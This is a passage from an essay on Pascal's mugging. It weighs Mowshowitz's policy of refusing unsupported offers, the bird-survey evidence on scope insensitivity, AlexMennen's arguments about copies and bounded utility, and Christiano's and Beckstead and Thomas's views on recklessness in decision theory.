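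This discount comes from experience of how often impressive claims turn out to be wrong, so it avoids the complaint that Yudkowsky fitted his probabilities to his preferences. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, defended a strong prior against claims of huge impact in a similar way. According to *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, he argued that such a prior should emerge from life experience, and that its usefulness against muggers was merely a nice consequence. Experience is a much better guide to ordinary projects and charities than to Matrix Lords, and Mowshowitz gives no method for extending the discount to them.

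### Birds, children and evolution

Scope insensitivity is the tendency to value a good outcome about equally whether it affects a few individuals or many. Mowshowitz suggests thinking of it as evolution's defence against Pascal's mugging: "The one child is real. Ten thousand might not be." He thinks this defence has a drawback, since someone who would pay $80 to save either 2,000 or 20,000 birds could end up paying $800 to save 20,000 in ten batches. He says that scope insensitivity and multiplying claimed numbers by their probabilities both leave a person open to Dutch books.

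His bird numbers match those in a well-known survey reported in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992). The researchers collected 1,205 questionnaires at two shopping malls in Georgia in May and June 1991. Respondents read about migratory waterfowl that die in ponds of waste oil, then stated the most their household would agree to pay each year, through higher prices, for wire nets over the ponds. Each questionnaire gave one of three figures for how many deaths the nets would prevent.

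| Birds saved each year | Mean payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 |

The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the three sets of answers. One of their two statistical models produced a higher average for 200,000 birds ($123, against about $80), but the difference was only marginally significant and the other model fitted better.

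The survey is less damning than the table suggests, for several reasons. Each respondent saw only one figure, so nobody knowingly gave the same answer for 2,000 birds and for 200,000. Respondents also read that the deaths amounted to "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" or "about 2 percent" of the waterfowl in the region, and anyone who went by the percentages would have seen three small losses. Strict proportionality was never realistic, since the average household would have had to pay $8,000 a year for 200,000 birds. In addition, Exxon had hired the research group after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, expecting surveys of this type to help determine what it owed. One of the researchers, Kevin Boyle, later wrote that the company put no pressure on them.

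Even taken at face value, the survey gives little support to the idea that scope insensitivity evolved as a defence against liars. The respondents had no particular reason to think that anyone had inflated the number of birds. If scope insensitivity protects people from false claims, it should weaken when they can verify the number, but Desvousges and colleagues did not vary how believable the figure was.

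A commenter on Mowshowitz's post raised two other doubts. The first was that our ancestors probably met few people who made claims about enormous numbers. The second was that the effect begins with only two victims. The commenter cited studies in which appeals for a single child raised more money than appeals for two children or eight, and suspected that giving depends on how strongly the donor feels connected to the recipient.

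Mowshowitz replied that the two doubts resolve each other. Our ancestors dealt with two people all the time, so a response that begins at two had plenty of opportunity to evolve, and a general solution would be expected to extend to a thousand. That explains how the habit could have arisen without large numbers, but it weakens the reason he gave for it. A claim about two children is nearly as easy to check as a claim about one, so a defence against unverifiable claims is of little use there.

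The evidence about single victims has also weakened since 2017. Much of it concerns the identifiable-victim effect, in which people give more to a particular person than to victims described by statistics. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, attributed this to sympathy, arguing that people decide intuitively and that an identifiable victim is more likely to move them. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to repeat their work, by Maier and colleagues in 2024, which failed. The estimated effect was zero to three decimal places, and the upper end of its confidence interval corresponded to only 0.3% of the variation in people's responses. UK Fundraising's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, a trade-press account of a wider screening, reports that the effect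 also failed to replicate in field experiments.

These failures bear only indirectly on the commenter's objection, which was about the number of victims rather than how donors learn about them. If donors give the same amount for one child as for eight, the preference for one child disappears, but the insensitivity to numbers remains and still begins at two. The screening did support "unit asking", in which fundraisers have donors consider helping one person before deciding how many to help. Its success suggests that people's responses to numbers depend partly on how fundraisers ask, which is some evidence against the idea of a fixed defence. Mowshowitz's policy does not need the evolutionary story, however, because refusing to reward unsupported numbers would make sense even if scope insensitivity were simply a mistake.

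### Whether liars would find out

Another commenter objected to the policy itself, arguing that nobody in real life claims to control the fates of 3↑↑↑3 people, so nobody would discover that the trick worked on you. Even if you announced online that you would pay, the commenter argued, readers would be unlikely to both want to cheat you and be able to reach you for less than five dollars.

In the formula, the commenter is saying that c is larger than it looks because the imitator has to find his victim. This is right if only one person in a city pays and everyone else refuses. Mowshowitz put the chance that someone would try the mugging on him within a year at one in ten or more, but he thought they would do it for fun, and people who have read his blog pose little threat to the general public.

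The objection is much weaker when many people share the same way of deciding. An imitator then needs no information about any individual, because he can try the story on strangers and see how often it works. He can do this by email, without meeting them. If each email costs a tenth of a cent, again an invented figure, he breaks even when one recipient in 5,000 sends five dollars.

The commenter also argued that fear of imitators would not justify refusing everyone. A person who would otherwise want to pay could do so unless the mugger asked for too much or too many muggers had already turned up. Paying five dollars at most once a year would be a low price for even a remote chance of saving a vast number of lives.

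This compromise is better than a flat refusal for one person acting alone, but it is much less attractive as a shared policy. If a hundred million people adopted it, they would offer liars up to $500 million a year, and the liars would compete to reach each person before the annual allowance ran out. An honest Matrix Lord with no evidence would usually arrive too late. Paying only after a display that is hard to produce keeps the money away from the liars and still lets him collect, since he can produce one. That is enough only if losses to liars can matter at all beside a tiny chance of saving 3↑↑↑3 people, a premise the same commenter rejected.

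## Whether the policy works when utility is unbounded

Another commenter on Mowshowitz's post objected that, without a leverage penalty, anything liars could take from people on Earth hardly matters. An agent that values 3↑↑↑3 lives 3↑↑↑3 times as much as one should accept losses to any number of liars for a tiny chance that one mugger is honest.

### The cost of liars

Compare two policies. Both pay after the sky scene, but one of them also pays for bare offers. Let q be the chance that paying for bare offers will at some point satisfy an honest Matrix Lord who would otherwise have walked away. Let N be the number of lives he would save, and C the total cost of paying liars, measured in lives. Refusing bare offers is the better policy only if

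qN < C, or equivalently q < C/N.

Suppose a hundred million people each lose five dollars a year to liars for a thousand years, and every $5,000 could have saved a life. The loss comes to $500 billion, or 10^8 lives. If N is a googol and q is 10^-50, paying saves 10^50 lives in expectation, far more than the 10^8 lost. If N is 3↑↑↑3, refusing makes sense only when q is below 10^8/3↑↑↑3, which is a leverage penalty with a slightly larger numerator. Even if liars could kill everyone on Earth, the numerator would only rise to about 10^10.

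Adding more liars doesn't change this. They make any particular mugger less likely to be honest, but an honest Lord is still just as likely to turn up. If the agent can pay only one mugger in a billion, q falls by a factor of a billion, which is trivial next to 3↑↑↑3. The commenter who doubted that liars would find their victims thought such an agent would keep paying until it ran out of money, then try to get more with the desperation of an addict.

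### Mowshowitz's replies

Mowshowitz's favorite answer is that his reasons for refusing also apply beyond Earth. The people he might save may reason as he does, so his decision may be correlated with theirs. They "can't all be given this opportunity", so if they all adopt a policy of paying, most of the payments will go to liars. He applies the same reasoning to the Matrix Lords. If their ancestors had spent their industrial period mugging one another with stories about Matrix Lords, they might never have built the Matrix, and he wouldn't exist.

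This reply raises C instead of lowering q. If the number of people who reason like him grows in proportion to N, so do their losses to liars, and N drops out of the comparison. He can then refuse without believing that the mugger's chance of honesty is 1/N. But he borrows Hanson's premise that very few of the N people can be in a unique position, and he also needs the N people to be exposed to liars. An offer to save 3↑↑↑3 pigs creates no such cost, because pigs can't lose money to liars. The story about the Lords' ancestors is much weaker, since it guesses at the history of an unknown universe, and someone could make an equally large guess in favour of paying.

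Hiller and Hasan's *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2023) also considers stakes beyond the mugger's own offer. Their "many muggers" response, which they intend to be consistent with classical decision theory, resembles the objection to Pascal's wager that there are many possible gods, any of whom might reward a different choice. Mowshowitz's version has the advantage of giving a specific reason to think the other stakes favour refusal. Without such a reason, the response is open to Yudkowsky's earlier point that nothing forces these possibilities to cancel exactly.

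Mowshowitz also thinks he can manage without the other worlds. He chooses his policy before any mugger appears. At that point he gives a lot of weight to people who are lying or crazy and very little to honest muggers who offer no evidence, because "my probability really is that low". Hearing the claim raises his probability, but he keeps the policy.

This brings the leverage penalty back, because the starting probability has to be below C/N. Mowshowitz applies the penalty when he chooses the policy instead of when he hears the offer. Under Yudkowsky's exception for astonishing evidence, by contrast, he revises his prior only after the sky opens, and then acts on the new probability.

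Mowshowitz revises his probability when he hears the claim, which makes him more vulnerable than Yudkowsky to AlexMennen's argument about calibration, because people are much more likely to hear such a claim than to see a torn sky. Suppose the claim would raise his probability to 10^-50, and the chance of hearing it from a stranger who has never read about the puzzle is one in a million. His probability should then have been at least 10^-56 before he heard it. He says he would abandon the policy if the evidence exposed a logical mistake in it, and choosing the policy based on far too low a probability looks like such a mistake.

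Finally, he argues that Bayes's rule often implies something much like a leverage penalty anyway. This openly brings back the penalty, but "often" is not enough, because a single exception with a large enough N will dominate the calculation.

Mowshowitz also wants a larger calculated impact to make an opportunity more exciting, so his discount must grow more slowly than N. If the probability falls in proportion to 1/N^0.9, the expected number of lives saved grows as N^0.1. This is 10^10 lives when N is a googol, and far more than a googolplex when N is 3↑↑↑3. He could let the excitement level off at a maximum, but that would require either a penalty close to 1/N for large N or a bound on utility.

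### A universe full of copies

AlexMennen had already argued that thinking in terms of policies makes the leverage penalty irrelevant. He used updateless decision theory, a close relative of functional decision theory. An updateless agent picks the policy with the best expected results before taking its own observations into account.

He imagined a universe containing 3↑↑↑3 copies of you. A Matrix Lord disguised as an ordinary human approaches one copy, explains his powers without offering solid evidence, and kills all the others if that copy refuses to pay five dollars. None of the other copies experiences or hallucinates anything similar.

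This hypothesis is extremely unlikely, but the leverage penalty can't lower its probability to 1/3↑↑↑3. All the copies follow the same policy and the Lord will meet one of them, so the hypothesis doesn't require you to be that one. Being approached is overwhelming evidence against the hypothesis, since almost no copy is approached, but an updateless agent chose its policy before receiving that evidence. AlexMennen concluded that an agent who values lives linearly, so that N lives are worth N times as much as one, should adopt a policy of paying.

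A commenter pointed out that he had left out the copies who meet frauds. If there are N copies of you, a policy of paying also costs five dollars for every copy that a fraud approaches, and the number of those copies grows with N. Let h be the probability of the world with the honest Lord, and r the probability of a world with N copies and only frauds. Suppose frauds approach one copy in 10^10, and count five dollars as a thousandth of a life. Paying is better only if

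hN > r × (N/10^10) × 0.001, or h > r/10^13.

N cancels out, so the agent should refuse if the honest Lord's world is less than one ten-trillionth as likely as the world of frauds. The commenter thought the rulers of a vast Matrix were "pretty unlikely to mug you for petty cash". The sky scene changes the result because so few frauds could produce it. If only one copy in 10^30 sees a fake or hallucinated version, the threshold falls to r/10^33, which makes paying much easier to justify.

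These are Mowshowitz's two verdicts, and the calculation uses no probability near 1/3↑↑↑3. It also makes his argument about correlated agents more precise. The penalty still returns in one sense. Frauds approach so many of the copies that a copy estimating the chance that its own mugger is honest would get a result proportional to 1/N. But this penalty follows from counting the people the policy affects and doesn't have to be added to the prior.

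AlexMennen agreed that the commenter seemed to be right, but he showed in a follow-up post that considering ever larger populations keeps reversing the answer. The next hypothesis has N^2 copies, N of whom meet honest Lords who each control the fates of N others. This reverses the answer, and a world of N^2 copies who meet only frauds reverses it again. In the table, N is 3↑↑↑3, and each fraud world is more than 10^13 times as probable as the honest world of the same size.

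| World added to the calculation | Copies | Lives at stake | Better policy so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| One honest Lord | N | about N | Pay |
| Frauds only | N | N/10^13 | Refuse |
| N honest Lords | N^2 | about N^2 | Pay |
| Frauds only | N^2 | N^2/10^13 | Refuse |
| N^2 honest Lords | N^3 | about N^3 | Pay |

Larger worlds may be somewhat less probable because they take longer to describe, but that reduction is tiny compared with another factor of N. AlexMennen likens the result to the series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + ..., which has no sum. Grouping the terms as (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + ... appears to give 0, while 1 + (−1 + 1) + (−1 + 1) + ... appears to give 1.

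He therefore withdrew his claim that an agent with linear utility should pay. Such an agent's expected utilities don't converge, as de Blanc's theorem suggests, so it has no basis for preferring either policy. It could choose by always comparing worlds of the same size, which would favour refusal. That rule seems natural, but it doesn't follow from expected utility theory, and comparing each fraud world with the next larger honest world would favour paying.

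### Bounded utility

AlexMennen's own solution is that utility is bounded. By his definition, an agent has unbounded utility if, for any probability, however small, some outcome is good enough that the agent would make a fixed sacrifice for that chance of getting it. Someone who would refuse to pay five dollars for a given tiny chance of doing good, no matter how much good, therefore has bounded utility. He finds this attitude in *Pascal's Muggle*, where Yudkowsky is nervous about paying for a chance of 10^9/3↑↑↑3.

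AlexMennen also gives an example without a mugger. Humanity can either grow into a civilisation of 10^100 people living long and happy lives, or take a 10% chance of 10^102 such people and a 90% chance of immediate extinction. If utility is linear, the gamble has ten times the expected utility. He expects almost everyone to turn it down, and the example has no liars or tiny probabilities that could explain their refusal.

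One commenter suggested that extinction might be worse than having no people. If extinction counts as a loss of more than 10^101 lives, even a linear calculation favours the safe option. AlexMennen replied that a large enough promised population would outweigh any fixed loss. Another commenter tentatively preferred the gamble.

The example is better evidence against linear utility than against unbounded utility. An agent whose utility was the logarithm of the population would also refuse the gamble, though its utility would be unbounded. The logarithm of 3↑↑↑3 is far larger than a googolplex, so the mugger could still tempt this agent. To show that utility is bounded, AlexMennen must also claim that people would refuse the mugger however high he raised the stakes. Mowshowitz agrees that he would refuse a bare offer at any stakes but gives a different reason, so we can't tell from the refusal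 alone whether his utility is bounded.

A different argument for a bound comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who derived both probabilities and utilities from axioms about rational preference. A commenter explained that these axioms imply that utility is bounded. If it were unbounded, two gambles could both have infinite expected utility even though one was clearly better. The agent would have to prefer the better gamble but also be indifferent between the two, because both expectations are infinite. The better-known theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern allows unbounded utility, but it guarantees only that the utility function works for gambles with finitely many outcomes, which excludes AlexMennen's endless sequence of larger worlds.

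In his example about calibration, AlexMennen gave the bare claim a probability of 10^-15. If five dollars is worth a thousandth of a life, an agent using that probability refuses to pay only if its utility is bounded at 10^12 lives or less, roughly a hundred times the world's present population. Mowshowitz's policy would allow a higher bound. If 10^-15 is also the chance that a policy of paying would ever satisfy an honest Lord, and the policy would lose 10^8 lives, the bound could be as high as 10^23 lives. Losses to liars can matter in this case because the possible gain is finite.

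Even 10^23 is tiny compared with the 10^80 centuries of life that Yudkowsky thought our descendants might have. Mowshowitz grants that a bound would solve the problem, but he sets bounds aside, partly because he thinks utility "shouldn't be very bounded" and partly because he considers the unbounded case important for artificial general intelligence (AGI).

A commenter replied that if humans don't have unbounded utility functions, we presumably wouldn't want AIs to have them either. Mowshowitz answered that an AGI should serve a group rather than one person. He had in mind coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should pursue what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. In his view, a practically unlimited group of potential people would have practically unbounded utility even if each member's utility were tightly bounded.

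The reply was that people who don't exist until after the AGI is built have little influence over its design. We may care about satisfying their preferences, but our own utility functions already include that concern. This is a good answer because Mowshowitz's total grows without limit only if each additional person adds about as much as the last, which is close to the linear utility that AlexMennen rejects.

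AlexMennen considers one way to keep linear utility and still have a bound, which is to suppose that there is only a finite amount of reality, as in Yudkowsky's "magical reality fluid", and that each experience matters in proportion to its share. An agent that thinks its own share is 10^-100 must also think that nothing can matter more than 10^100 times as much as it does. A mugger's claim to control 3↑↑↑3 times the agent's share can therefore be true only if that share is much smaller than the agent thought. If the agent gives that less than a 10^-100 chance, it can refuse. AlexMennen doubts that we have strong reasons to believe in such a measure, and thinks it would be wrong to invent one just to settle our preferences.

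### People who are wrong about their importance

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano later tried to recover ordinary behaviour without a strong leverage penalty. He had proved that unbounded utilities conflict with basic principles of rational preference, and discussed the results with Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on functional decision theory.

Christiano thinks people could easily come to believe that the welfare of 3↑↑↑3 potential people depends on a few pivotal events, by the same kind of argument that leads some people to believe this about 10^100. But a universe that large would plausibly also contain around 3↑↑↑3 people who wrongly believed they were taking part in such an event. If they all made sacrifices as a result, their combined losses would be comparable to the stakes of the real event. An agent that takes these people into account will let the pivotal event dominate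 its decisions only if it has ordinary evidence that it is taking part in that event.

This argument has the same structure as the correction to AlexMennen's example, but it needs neither copies nor liars. It assumes that a universe with more value also contains more people who can be mistaken. Christiano calls this connection between value and agency plausible but not obvious. A universe full of pigs would again be an exception.

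Christiano thinks no argument, including this one, rescues unbounded utility, because "the entire procedure is screwed". His own preferences are close to bounded. Comparing equally simple universes of size 10^20 and 10^30, he might care about the larger one twice as much, or only 1.000001 times as much, but not 10^10 times as much.

Soares wondered whether the problem was allowing agents to combine infinitely many gambles into one. Christiano replied that our actual beliefs already have this form. He said that universes with 3↑↑↑3 people seem only about 2^1000 times less likely than our own, and that he had never heard anyone seriously argue for certainty that the world isn't giant. The leverage penalty doesn't provide that certainty either.

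### The price of every answer

Bounding utility has a drawback too. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that any theory of choice under uncertainty must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. Under a reckless theory, an arbitrarily small chance of success is worth taking if the prize is large enough. Under a timid theory, a vastly better prize is sometimes not worth a slightly lower chance of winning it. Under a non-transitive theory, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

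Suppose you can certainly save one life, and someone offers to multiply the number saved by ten billion in exchange for reducing the probability of success by 1% of its current value. Each such trade looks excellent, but after 10,000 of them the chance of saving anyone is about 2 × 10^-44. Accepting every trade and ranking the results consistently therefore leads to recklessness. An agent with bounded utility eventually stops trading, because once the prize's utility is close to the bound, saving ten billion times as many lives adds almost nothing.

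A leverage penalty can avoid the problem in practice by making the later gambles too improbable to arise. One defence of such priors compares them with Occam's razor, which we need in order to learn anything, even though experience can't justify it without circularity. The comparison is weakened by the fact that an agent can learn without a leverage penalty and can avoid paying muggers by bounding its utility. Christiano's discussion with Soares raises another difficulty, which is that people can have preferences about gambles that could never occur, and those preferences may be inconsistent.

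Mowshowitz's policy doesn't help with these trades, because they involve no mugger. If physicists had built the device that determines the outcome and anyone could check the odds, accepting a small chance of success would not encourage anyone to lie. An agent with unbounded utility would need some other reason to refuse the trade.
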